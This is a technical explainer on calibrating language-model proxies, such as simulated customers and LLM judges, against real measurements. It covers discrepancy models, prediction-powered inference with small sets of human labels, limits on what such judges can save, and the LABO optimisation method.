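Informed priors, like the constraints on friction, add the missing information, but someone has to have it. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models*, teaching material for physicists, warns that scientists often find it hard to specify this precisely where a theory holds. A weaker prior, in Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, lets the variance of the discrepancy grow with x, which assumes only that the theory is more reliable at small x than at large x.

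Even this much may not be known about a language-model simulator. An engineer knows that friction vanishes at zero effort, but nobody can name a kind of conversation in which simulated customers are certain to behave like real ones. The bank's best substitute is to use real data to measure one part of the problem separately. It could survey its customers to estimate the share who are impatient, or have people regrade transcripts to find out how often the LLM judge passes failed conversations.

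Plumlee uses an orthogonality constraint, which allows only discrepancies that the simulator could not have reproduced by a small change in its settings. The integral of δ(x) × ∂f_L/∂θ over the range of x must be zero. For the simple machine, ∂f_L/∂θ is x, so x δ(x) must integrate to zero, and the least-squares slope is the efficiency that satisfies this. The constraint removes a source of confounding and sharpens the estimate, but the estimate is of the best-fitting efficiency rather than the physical one. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, calculate the best-fitting value as 0.566 for efforts between 0.2 and 4. Plumlee accepts estimating the best-fitting value because he treats θ as determined by the simulator and the chosen measure of fit, whether or not it has a physical meaning.

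Li and Xiong want the physical value, so they fix the average discrepancy in advance. The efficiency estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If they assume the discrepancy averages zero over the whole range, the estimate is 0.574. If they assume this only for efforts up to 1, where friction matters less, it is 0.628. An average of about −0.16 over the whole range would give exactly 0.65, but an analyst would already need to know the friction losses to choose that number.

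The orthogonality constraint may also make little difference in practice. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) reports very similar results with and without the constraint, and cautions that some confounding may remain.

The third approach is to fit in stages. According to *Elastic Bayesian Model Calibration* (2023), Kennedy and O'Hagan fixed some parameters of their Gaussian processes in advance, partly to save computation and partly because the data could not identify all the parameters at once. An analyst might use the proxy runs alone to estimate how smoothly the proxy varies, fix that value, and only then fit θ and δ. This makes the calculation more stable but adds no information about how to divide the real result between θ and δ. It also treats the fixed values as certain, which makes intervals too narrow, as in the four-version example.

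### The same ambiguity with four versions

The confounding doesn't need unknown settings, because ρ and δ can also substitute for each other. The least-squares line for the bank's four versions had a slope of 0.66 and an intercept, or average discrepancy, of 0.071. If the bank instead assumes that the discrepancy averages zero, as many Gaussian process priors do, the line has to pass through the origin. Its slope, from the same four pairs of proxy and real scores, is then

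ρ = (0.50 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.46 + 0.70 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.59) / (0.50² + 0.60² + 0.70² + 0.80²) = 1.333 / 1.74 = 0.77.

| Proxy score | Real score | Line with intercept (ρ = 0.66) | Line through the origin (ρ = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | not measured | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | not measured | 0.57 | 0.57 |
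| 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The typical error on the four measured versions is 1.0 point with the intercept and 1.6 points without it. Four versions are too few to choose between the two lines, because the intercept of 0.071 has a standard error of 0.043. The lines give nearly the same prediction for the fifth version, which has a proxy score of 0.75, but their predictions differ by five points for a version with a proxy score of 0.20.

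A flexible discrepancy allows many more combinations. With ρ set to 1, discrepancies of −0.10, −0.14, −0.15 and −0.21 reproduce all four real scores exactly. The bank could describe the proxy as exaggerating differences between versions, or as correctly scaled but overestimating better versions by more. Both descriptions fit the data equally well and differ only in what they imply outside it.

### Prompts, models and temperature as settings

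A language model's prompt, its temperature and the choice of model all act like θ. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, whose true values scientists want to know, from tuning parameters, which they adjust only to improve the fit. The machine's efficiency is a physical parameter, whereas a temperature of 0.7 is a tuning parameter, because it describes nothing about customers and the bank doesn't need to know its "true" value. The prompt may also state that 60% of customers are impatient. That percentage has a true value, so the bank shouldn't infer it from whichever prompt fits best.

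Tuning a prompt also uses up paired data. If the bank tries fifty prompts on its four versions and keeps the one whose scores come closest to the real ones, the fit will look good partly by luck, and the remainders will understate the discrepancy for a fifth version. To estimate that discrepancy fairly, the bank needs pairs it didn't use to choose the prompt.

Some of the uncertainty about settings can be assessed without real data. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) separates internal discrepancy, which an analyst can assess by experimenting on the simulator, from external discrepancy, which no such experiment can reveal. To assess internal discrepancy, the analyst runs the simulator at one input under many reasonable variations of choices that are normally fixed. The average shift and the variance of the results describe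 the internal discrepancy at that input. The analyst then repeats this at other inputs and, if the shift or variance differs between them, models how it changes.

The bank could do the same with several language models and ten prompts that a sensible engineer might have written. Seshadri and colleagues found this kind of sensitivity when they varied the model that played the customer, which changed an agent's success rate by up to nine points. A large spread is a reason to distrust any single prompt, but a small spread is weaker evidence for trusting one, because all ten prompts may produce customers who are too cooperative. That shared error is part of the external discrepancy, and the bank can find it only with real customers.

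### Random answers flatten the slope

Suppose the bank asks a language model to predict each version's resolution rate, and the prediction varies when the bank repeats the question. Some of the highest single predictions will be high by luck, and the real scores for those versions will not be correspondingly high. A line fitted to real scores against single predictions is therefore flatter than one fitted against the model's long-run average predictions.

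*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* derives the size of this effect for a linear relationship. Let S² be the variance of the long-run averages between cases, and σ² the variance of single answers around the average for their case. If the bank averages K answers per case, the fitted slope approaches ρ multiplied by the reliability ratio,

reliability = S² / (S² + σ²/K).

In the four-version example, S is about 0.11. Let single answers also have a standard deviation of 0.11, and let the true slope be 0.66 and the true discrepancy have a standard deviation of 0.015. With many pairs, the fits would come out as follows:

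| Answers averaged (K) | Reliability ratio | Fitted slope | Standard deviation of remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.034 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.022 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.015 |

With one answer per version, the estimated slope is half its true size, and the discrepancy looks more than three times as large as it is. A team that saw only this fit might conclude that the language model is a poor proxy for customers, when the main problem is that the team collected too few answers per version.

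The flattened slope of 0.33 is still the right one for predicting a new version from a single answer, because it allows for the noise in that answer. It becomes wrong when the bank changes K. A ten-point difference between two averages of many answers corresponds to a real difference of 6.6 points, but the line fitted to single answers gives 3.3. The same problem arises in an A/B test that averages predictions over thousands of users. Averaging removes the noise from the two group means but leaves the slope flattened, so the estimated treatment effect shrinks by the reliability ratio. In a simulation designed to be difficult, with a true effect of 0.30, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* reports an average estimate of about 0.02 with one answer per person and 0.28 with 200.

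Five or ten answers are often enough when the model states a number directly, but a simulated conversation that ends in success or failure is much noisier. For the four versions, the reliability ratio would be about 0.05 with one conversation each and 0.92 with 200 each, at $20 per version. The bank can also recover ρ by dividing the fitted slope by the reliability ratio, because it can estimate σ² from repeated answers.

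Lowering the temperature reduces σ² but doesn't always help. At a very low temperature, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, which may differ less from case to case than the average answer does. In that case, S² shrinks too. The better temperature is the one with the higher reliability ratio, and the bank can use a higher temperature if it averages more answers.

Noise in the real scores can also be mistaken for discrepancy. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* points out that when the discrepancy changes very quickly from one input to the next, an analyst may be unable to distinguish it from measurement error. With one trial per version, a real score three points below the line could reflect a peculiarity of that version or an unlucky sample of customers. A second trial of the same version would help to distinguish them.

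### Real results in the prompt

A language model can use real test results when it makes a prediction, unlike a coarse airflow simulation, which runs without the wind tunnel results. The bank might put the real scores of its four versions in the prompt and ask the language model to predict the score of a fifth. Including those scores may well improve the prediction, but it also violates the Kennedy–O'Hagan model's assumption that the proxy and the discrepancy are independent.

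The most obvious failure occurs when the bank estimates the discrepancy from the same four versions whose scores are in the prompt, because the model can copy those scores. The fitted slope is then close to 1, and the remainders and the standard deviation for the fifth version are close to zero. If the model's predictions for new versions are wrong by about five points, the bank will have no sign of it.

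To avoid this, the bank can leave out one version at a time. It asks about each of the four versions with only the other three in the prompt, then computes the discrepancy from those answers. With hundreds of pairs, it can leave out a group at a time. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* uses cross-fitting, which follows the same principle, to fit its correction. It divides past experiments into five groups and corrects the predictions in each group with a relationship learned from the other four.

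Leaving pairs out does not fully restore independence. Suppose the third version does better than the line predicts, and the fifth version closely resembles it. A Gaussian process for the discrepancy then raises the prediction for the fifth version. But the language model also had the third version's real score in its prompt when it predicted the fifth, and may already have raised its answer for the same reason. The bank would then count the same evidence twice. As a simple safeguard, the bank can run the whole procedure, prompt and correction together, to predict each version's score without using that version's real score anywhere, and estimate the uncertainty from the resulting errors.

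Real results can also enter through the training data, where the bank can't remove them. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* tested for this by having a model complete 300 old headlines from their first four words. The completions overlapped with the real headlines no more than is usual for text that a model has not memorised. This makes it less likely that the model had memorised the experiments, but it doesn't directly test whether the model had learned the click rates.

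### When the model changes

A fitted ρ and δ apply only to one combination of model, prompt and temperature. Suppose the bank replaces its judge with a newer model that scores every version 0.05 higher. The fifth version's proxy score rises from 0.75 to 0.80, and the old line's prediction of its real score rises from 0.57 to 0.60, even though the agent has not changed. Unlike this uniform shift, a change in slope also distorts comparisons between versions. In the simulations in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, a change of 0.1 in the slope after calibration moved the estimated treatment effect by 0.075, a quarter of the true effect.

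The real measurements remain valid as long as the customers and the agent versions stay the same. The bank can run the four versions through the new simulator and judge for about $80 and fit the line again. It therefore makes sense to keep every tested version runnable, along with the exact prompt and model that produced each proxy score. A better model may have a smaller discrepancy, but the bank won't know until it rescores the pairs.

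### When the sum is enough

Many of the bank's decisions need only the sum ρ f_L + δ. If it wants the resolution rate of a version similar to those it has tried, 0.66 with an intercept and 0.77 without one work equally well. Similarly, the simple machine model predicted correctly within the range of the data even though its efficiency was wrong. For such uses, an analyst can even do without an explicit discrepancy. *Bayesian surrogate training on multiple data sources* (Reiser, Bürkner and Guthke, 2026) describes one method, which trains separate models on simulated and real data and combines their predictions using weights.

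To explain a result, the bank has to estimate each part separately. A match between the trial and a simulator with 60% impatient customers doesn't establish that 60% of the bank's customers are impatient, and a fitted ρ below 1 doesn't establish that its judge exaggerates differences. The bank also needs the separation to apply the correction to new cases, such as a much worse agent, a new group of customers or a fix aimed at impatient customers. It has to know which part of the old correction will still apply, and the old pairs are consistent with several answers.

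Similar cases are also harder to identify for a language model than for a machine with one input. The judge that passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures gave the version with more confident wording a score of 0.70. An ordinary version with that score would resolve 67% of problems, but this one resolved 60%. A similar proxy score did not imply a similar resolution rate, because the judge responded to the confident wording, which none of the paired versions had. When a new version differs in a way that might affect the judge or the simulated customer, the bank needs a real trial of at least one version with that difference before it relies on the sum.

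## Correcting an average score with a small set of human labels

Often the bank wants just one number, such as the share of problems that a single version of its agent resolves. For that, it needs only the average discrepancy, which it can estimate from a random sample of conversations graded by people. It doesn't have to know how the discrepancy varies from one conversation to the next.

Suppose the LLM judge passes 80% of 10,000 transcripts. The bank draws another 200 at random from the same traffic, and both people and the judge grade them. People pass 70% of the 200, while the judge passes 78%. The judge is eight points too generous on this sample, so the bank lowers its 80% to 72%. With f_L for the judge's score and f_R for the human label, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the calculation is

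estimate = mean of f_L over the 10,000 + mean of (f_R − f_L) over the 200 = 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.78) = 0.72.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It works because both samples come from the same traffic, so the judge's mean has the same expected value in each. The two judge terms cancel in expectation and leave the human mean. This method works for a discrepancy of any shape, whereas a Gaussian process needs assumptions about how smoothly the discrepancy changes.

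The bank also doesn't need to know why the judge errs. Correcting for a suspected cause can make a judge less accurate, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found with judges that favour long answers. On a set of news summaries, people also preferred the longer ones, and removing the judge's preference for length cut its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

The method depends on how the bank chose the 200 transcripts. If they all came from customers who had complained, people might pass 40% of them and the judge 60%. The bank would subtract those 20 points from the judge's overall average and report 60%. The bank can still sample unequally if it knows each conversation's chance of being selected and weights the grades to match. For example, it can grade disputes twice as often as other conversations if it gives each graded dispute half the weight.

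The 200 transcripts must also be ones the team didn't use to tune the judge's prompt, because the method needs predictions made independently of the labelled data (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026).

### How much to trust the judge

The precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Let the 200 transcripts divide as follows:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
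|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 132 | 8 | 140 |
| People fail | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The human-minus-judge difference is −1 for 24 transcripts, +1 for 8 and zero for the rest, so its variance is 32/200 − 0.08² = 0.154. The variance of the corrected estimate is

0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000 + 0.154 / 200 = 0.000016 + 0.00077 = 0.00078,

which is a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would have given 70% with a standard error of 3.2 points. Ten thousand judge scores have therefore bought a modest improvement, and nearly all the remaining noise comes from the 200 differences.

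With a worse judge, the correction can be noisier than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight λ (lambda) on the judge's contribution. For the bank, the weighted estimate is

0.70 + λ × (0.80 − 0.78).

With λ = 1 this estimate is the 72% from before, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's scores. The judge's score acts as a control variate, a quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and whose mean the analyst knows accurately from other data. The judge passed 78% of the labelled transcripts but 80% of the large sample, which suggests that the labelled transcripts were slightly harder than usual. The human figure of 70% is therefore probably a little low, and λ determines how far to raise it.

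With unlimited judge scores, the best λ is the covariance between human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge scores. This is the regression slope that Kennedy and O'Hagan call ρ, computed here across transcripts instead of across versions of the agent. For a pass/fail judge, the slope is the human pass rate on transcripts the judge passes minus the human pass rate on those it fails. In the table, people pass 132 of the 156 transcripts that the judge passes (85%) and 8 of the 44 that it fails (18%), so the slope is 0.66. With only 10,000 judge scores, the best λ falls to 0.65, which gives an estimate of 71.3% with a standard error of 2.6 points.

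### The ceiling on saved labels

Suppose the bank has so many judge scores that it knows the judge's mean exactly. With n human labels, the variance of the weighted estimate is

[ Var(f_R) − 2λ Cov(f_R, f_L) + λ² Var(f_L) ] / n.

Setting λ to Cov(f_R, f_L) / Var(f_L) minimizes the variance of the corrected average, which becomes Var(f_R) × (1 − R²) / n, where R is the correlation between human and judge scores on individual items. The average of the human labels alone has variance Var(f_R) / n, so it would need 1/(1 − R²) times as many labels to be equally precise.

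| Correlation R | Worth of each human label, at most | Labels needed to match 200 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 20 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that for pass/fail scores, no other unbiased estimator can exceed this ceiling using the same data. Their proof covers methods that use only the two sets of scores, not the content of the items.

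The bank's judge has R = 0.60, so each human label combined with judge scores is worth at most 1.56 labels used without the judge. With 10,000 judge scores it is already worth 1.55, so there is no point in buying more. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* reports a similar plateau when estimating the share of relevant products among the top four search results. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human-labelled ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about the same reduction as 18 more human labels would have given. The judging cost $946, but 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same standard error at about a twentieth of the cost, assuming every query costs the same.

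The method can still be useful when the saving is small. In a live search system, 100 human labels and 8,400 judgments from the model judge were enough to rank three versions, and an A/B test confirmed the order. The judge's raw scores were too high for all three versions and could not separate them.

A team can also turn the calculation round and ask how many human reviews it needs. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n*, the number of reviews that a study would need without a judge. If the judge scores N items in total, including the reviewed ones, the formula rearranges to

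n = N / [ 1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²) ].

In her example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70 (a correlation of 0.84). With 2,000 judge scores, 65 human reviews are enough. Collecting more judge scores can't reduce the number of reviews needed below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60. For the bank's judge, with an R² of 0.36, the same target takes 129 reviews and 10,000 judge scores.

The formula requires an estimate of R² before the study starts, usually from a pilot. If the bank plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.36, its 65 reviews and 2,000 scores will give an average as precise as one from 100 human reviews, instead of the 200 it wanted.

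### Correcting with the judge's two error rates

Lee and colleagues use a different correction, which epidemiologists developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It relies on the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes that it passes, and its specificity, the share of real failures that it fails. From the table, these are 132/140 = 94% and 36/60 = 60%. If p is the judge's pass rate on the large sample, the corrected rate is

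The corrected average score is (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.943 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.737.

The methods give these results for the same data:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.800 | 0.004, plus unknown bias |
| Human labels alone | 0.700 | 0.032 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.720 | 0.028 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.65 | 0.713 | 0.026 |
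| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.737 | 0.041 |

In this example, the last method is less precise than using the human labels alone. Dividing by 0.543 nearly doubles every error in the numerator. The formula also uses the 200 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the 70% pass rate that people gave those items.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that this ordering holds generally in large samples. Even unweighted prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity formula, unless the judge is perfect. The paper also showed that the weighted version is as precise as any method can be for pass/fail scores when the labelled items are a random sample. Fitting the success rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood is equally precise, because it uses all the information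 in the labels.

They then tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and the researchers kept 10% of the human votes as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for the win rate had these average widths:

| Method | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 0.27–0.30 |
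| Unweighted prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.76–0.96 |

An interval 0.76 wide barely constrains a win rate. The uncorrected judges' intervals were narrow, but in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair they never contained the true win rate.

Even the best of these corrections seems to have gained nothing over human votes alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes near a 50% win rate give a 90% interval 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges were weak, and even the best one had a correlation with people of only about 0.47, estimated from its error rates. With that correlation, a correction could make each human label worth at most about 1.3 labels used alone.

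The sensitivity and specificity formula works better than subtracting a fixed number of points when the success rate changes but the judge's error rates don't. With a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 60%, the bank's judge overestimates a version that resolves 70% of problems by eight points, but underestimates one that resolves 90% by about one point. Subtracting eight points from the better version's score would make it much too low, while the formula would still give the right score. The formula fails when the error rates change, as they did for the version with more confident wording.

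### Testing whether a version is good enough

The bank may only want to know whether a version meets its launch threshold of 70%, meaning it fails on fewer than 30% of problems. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this decision that limits the probability of approving a version that misses the threshold, here to 5%.

The test first converts the 30% failure threshold into the share of transcripts the judge would flag. The bank's judge flags 60% of real failures and 5.7% of successes, so if the agent failed on exactly 30% of problems, the judge would flag 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.057 = 22% of transcripts. It flagged 20% of the 10,000. If the bank treated the judge's error rates as exact, it would approve any version with fewer than 21.3% flagged, including this one.

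But the error rates come from only 60 failures and 140 successes. When Feng and colleagues account for the uncertainty in both rates, the cut-off falls to 18.1% and the version no longer passes. The human labels also give little evidence that it should pass, since the weighted estimate is only half a standard error above 70%.

In the paper's comparisons, every practical method performed much worse than a test that knew the judge's error rates exactly. Much of this gap therefore comes from having to estimate those rates from a small sample. The paper's own test approved good versions less often than tests based on prediction-powered inference, but it gives the bank an estimate of how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, which the bank can use to choose between judges.

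### When the judge is no better than the agent

Developers most need evaluations for new models, which are often better than the judge grading them. Dorner and colleagues asked how far such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed. They found that if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the model succeeds, it can reduce that number by at most half, however many judge scores there are.

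If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, a judge that passes every transcript agrees with people on 95% of them while providing no information. Any judge that agrees with people no more often than this must make at least as many mistakes as there are real failures. Its mistakes are either failures that it missed or false alarms, so it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches failures. This means that at most half of the transcripts it flags are real failures. If the judge's scores correlate positively with people's, R² is no larger than the fraction of flagged transcripts that are real failures multiplied by the share of real failures that the judge catches. That product can't exceed one half, so 1/(1 − R²) can't exceed two.

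A judge's agreement rate with people can be misleading. When the bank's agent resolves 70% of problems, the judge agrees with people on 84% of transcripts, and each human label is worth up to 1.56 labels used without the judge. If the agent improves to 95% and the judge's error rates stay the same, agreement rises to 93%, but each label is then worth at most 1.22. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge with any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100% can have no correlation with the truth.

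The theorem applies to pass/fail scores, randomly drawn labels and unbiased estimates, and requires an agreement rate of at least 50%. A related theorem covers judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. The limit loosens as the judge improves. In the more general version of the result, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the agent can make each label worth up to four.

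In tests on multiple-choice questions and on expert comparisons of chatbot answers, the ceiling stayed below two for nearly every combination of judge and model. With pass/fail scores, the only exception was strong models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge gave probabilities, the ceiling also slightly exceeded two for a model only 5% less accurate than the judge. These models date from 2024 or earlier. Current judges are far more capable, but the ceiling depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the agent's, so it still matters when the agent is also new.

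Dorner and colleagues point out some ways around the limit. Checking an answer may be much easier than producing it. For example, the bank's judge could look up whether a new card was sent, which is easier than handling the conversation. A team may also have enough data to train a specialised grader, or may want to evaluate a cheap model that is weaker than the judge.

### Methods that relax the conditions

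Later work tries to save more labels by dropping one of the theorem's conditions. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, use the text of each item as well as its scores. They had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 comparisons between chatbot answers, and its choice matched the human vote in 68% of them. They then estimated the win rate of one model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, which people preferred in 76% of its comparisons. The judge matched the human vote in 72% of these, whereas always choosing GPT-4-1106-Preview would have matched it in 76%. The correlation between the judge's choices and the human votes was only 0.18, so combining 100 human labels with the judge's choices gave at most the precision of 103 human labels alone.

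Xu and Sun trained a classifier to predict from the text which comparisons the judge and people would agree on, and used the judge's scores only for those comparisons. They applied the same filter to labelled and unlabelled comparisons, which keeps the estimate unbiased. With 100 to 500 labels, the filtered estimate had clearly lower error than human labels alone, while the ordinary weighted estimate had only marginally lower error. Filtering helps when a judge is informative on some items and misleading on others, because the two can cancel out in the overall correlation. However, the classifier also needs human labels for training, and a team with only 200 may not have enough.

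A team can also change how it samples items for human review. Kim considers 1,000 items in two equal groups, with R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match the precision of 200 human reviews, the best design is to review 94 items, 33 from the group where the judge is reliable and 61 from the other. Sampling both groups equally would take about 101 reviews, only slightly more. But a bad allocation, such as 150 items from the reliable group and 45 from the other, takes more than twice as many reviews as the best design for the same precision.

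Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, drop the requirement that the estimate be unbiased. They fit the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict each error rate to a plausible range, by default a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. This stops a few unusual labels from pushing the error rates to implausible values. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that also grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

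If the range is wrong, it leaves a bias that more data won't remove, so a team shouldn't keep a fixed range as it collects more data. Shen and colleagues' analysis of fixed error rates also indicates that, when the agent fails on 5% of problems, a small error in the assumed rate of false alarms biases the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed share of failures caught.

### What an average correction can't fix

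Suppose three quarters of the bank's conversations concern card delivery and the rest concern disputed payments. The judge scores deliveries two points too high and disputes 26 points too high. Its average error is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 26 = 8 points, so subtracting eight points corrects the overall score. But if the bank subtracts eight points from each group's score, the score for deliveries will be six points too low and the score for disputes 18 points too high.

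Correcting disputes separately means relying on the roughly 50 disputes among the 200 human labels, and an estimate from 50 labels can have a standard error of up to seven points. Differences between groups can be large. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the conversation, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

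Subtracting eight points from the average also doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. About 15% of the transcripts that the judge passes are really failures. If the bank wants to call back every customer whose problem remains unsolved, it needs a better judge or more human reviewers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found the same limit when correcting a judge's prompt. When most of the examples in the prompt were acceptances, the judge accepted far too many answers. Balancing the examples removed this inflation, but the judge's verdicts on individual answers were still unreliable.

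The correction applies only to the kind of traffic that the labels came from. The judge's error may differ between two versions, so the bank needs labels from both to compare them. At 200 labels per version, it would need 8,000 for its forty versions. To use fewer, it has to assume that similar versions have similar discrepancies, as the Kennedy–O'Hagan model does.

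## Optimisation experiments that mix language-model predictions with real measurements

The bank can find the best of its forty versions without scoring each one accurately. It can run trials one at a time and use the results to skip versions that are unlikely to win. Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing the next trial. The analyst fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses it to compute an acquisition function, which measures how useful a trial of each untested option would be. The analyst then tries the option with the highest value, updates the Gaussian process and repeats.

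A common acquisition function is the upper confidence bound, which is the predicted result plus a multiple of its standard deviation. In the reply-length example, the predictions after a trial at 100 words were 68% at 120 words (standard deviation 6 points) and 61% at 300 words (standard deviation 10 points). With a multiple of 1, the bounds are 74% and 71%, so the bank tries 120 words next. With a multiple of 2, they are 80% and 81%, so the bank tries 300 words, where the prediction is less certain.

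When a cheap source is available, the analyst has to choose which source to use as well as which option to test. Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016), in *Multi-Information Source Optimization*, make both choices at once. For each pair of option and source, they calculate how much one more result should raise the best predicted value, then divide that by the cost of getting the result.

### A language model as the cheap source

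*LABO*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, uses a language model's predictions as f_L in the Kennedy–O'Hagan model. The search starts with three real experiments on designs that the language model proposes. The language model then predicts the results of those three designs and of 50 others spread evenly over the search space.

LABO fits a Gaussian process to all the language-model predictions. Using the designs that have both a prediction f_L and a real result f_R, it chooses the scale factor ρ that minimises the sum of (f_R − ρ f_L)². It then fits a second Gaussian process to the remainders f_R − ρ f_L to model the discrepancy δ. The predicted real result at any design is ρ times the first process's mean plus the second's mean. Its variance is ρ² s_L² + s_δ², where s_L² and s_δ² are the variances of the two processes.

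LABO then uses the upper confidence bound to select two designs. After selecting the first, it temporarily treats that design's predicted result as known, so that the second is not a near copy. The language model, prompted with the task description and the real results so far, predicts the result of each design. A gate determines whether LABO also runs the real experiment. LABO then refits both Gaussian processes and repeats the cycle until it reaches its limit on real experiments.

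The gate looks at the discrepancy's share of the predictive variance,

share = s_δ² / (ρ² s_L² + s_δ²),

and orders a real experiment if the share exceeds 0.75. More predictions can reduce only s_L², so they become less useful as the share rises. For the bank's fifth version, the share was 56% when the discrepancy had a standard deviation of 0.015, and 93% when it had one of 0.05. The gate would rely on the proxy in the first case and order a customer trial in the second. That agrees with the earlier calculation of when more simulated conversations are worth buying.

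### Results on six tasks

LABO's main tests are searches for good formulations:

| Task | Inputs | Goal | Source of the "real" results |
|---|---|---|---|
| COF | 14 | A porous material that adsorbs xenon rather than krypton | Dataset of 608 simulated results |
| Fullerene | 3 | High yield of useful reaction products | Dataset of 246 results |
| PCE10 | 4 | Solar-cell blends that degrade little in light | Dataset of 1,040 measurements |
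| P3HT | 5 | High conductivity in a polymer film | Dataset of 233 results |
| Flow battery | 3 | High overall performance of an electrolyte | Dataset of 615 results |
| Sandwich | 20 | Good nutrition and about 1,200 kcal | Score calculated from the ingredients |

The "real experiments" therefore used existing data or a formula, which allowed methods to be compared without the expense of new laboratory work. However, the five datasets come from studies published between 2017 and 2024, so a language model may have learned from them in training, and LABO reports no test for this.

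The baselines for LABO were ordinary Bayesian optimisation and three methods that use a language model in other ways. LLAMBO uses it to propose designs, BOPRO repeatedly revises the prompt with selected past results, and CAKE uses it to adapt the Gaussian process's covariance function. Every method had the same budget of real experiments and was run with five random seeds. LABO had the best average result on each of the six tasks. A further task, with 86 inputs, was to find superconductors with a high critical temperature. LABO reached an average of 91 on it, compared with 80 for BOPRO, the next best method, and 58 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

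On the COF task, LABO needed 8 real experiments and 164 predictions to match what ordinary Bayesian optimisation achieved with 60 experiments. At an assumed $100 per experiment and $1 per prediction, LABO would cost $964 instead of $6,000. In this example, LABO would remain cheaper until a prediction cost about 30% as much as an experiment.

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation started from random designs, which may have contributed to LABO's advantage. When both methods started from designs proposed by the language model, LABO still did much better on the COF task. Replacing the predictions with random numbers from the same range made the search slower and its final result worse, so the predictions contained useful information. But this is a mild test of robustness, because random numbers don't favour any particular region. A language model with a consistent misconception could keep directing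 the search to the same bad designs.

The choice of language model made a modest difference. LABO used Intern S1, a model trained on scientific material, for its main experiments and also tested a small version of it, two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek V3.1. Larger models generally gave better final results, and the Qwen3 model that reasons before answering did better than the one that doesn't.

The COF and P3HT datasets come from multi-fidelity optimisation studies that already combined low-fidelity and high-fidelity sources. None of LABO's baselines uses a conventional low-fidelity source, so the experiments don't show whether a language model is a better proxy than a rough physical simulation.

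LABO also varied the gate's threshold on two tasks, with these average results:

| Threshold | COF: final selectivity | COF: predictions per experiment | Fullerene: final yield | Fullerene: predictions per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10.78 | 1.5 | 0.9490 | 1.5 |
| 0.65 | 10.93 | 1.9 | 0.9495 | 1.9 |
| 0.70 | 11.07 | 2.0 | 0.9511 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 11.23 | 2.7 | 0.9512 | 3.9 |
| 0.80 | 11.13 | 3.4 | 0.9506 | 5.7 |
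| 0.85 | 11.17 | 5.3 | 0.9499 | 14.6 |

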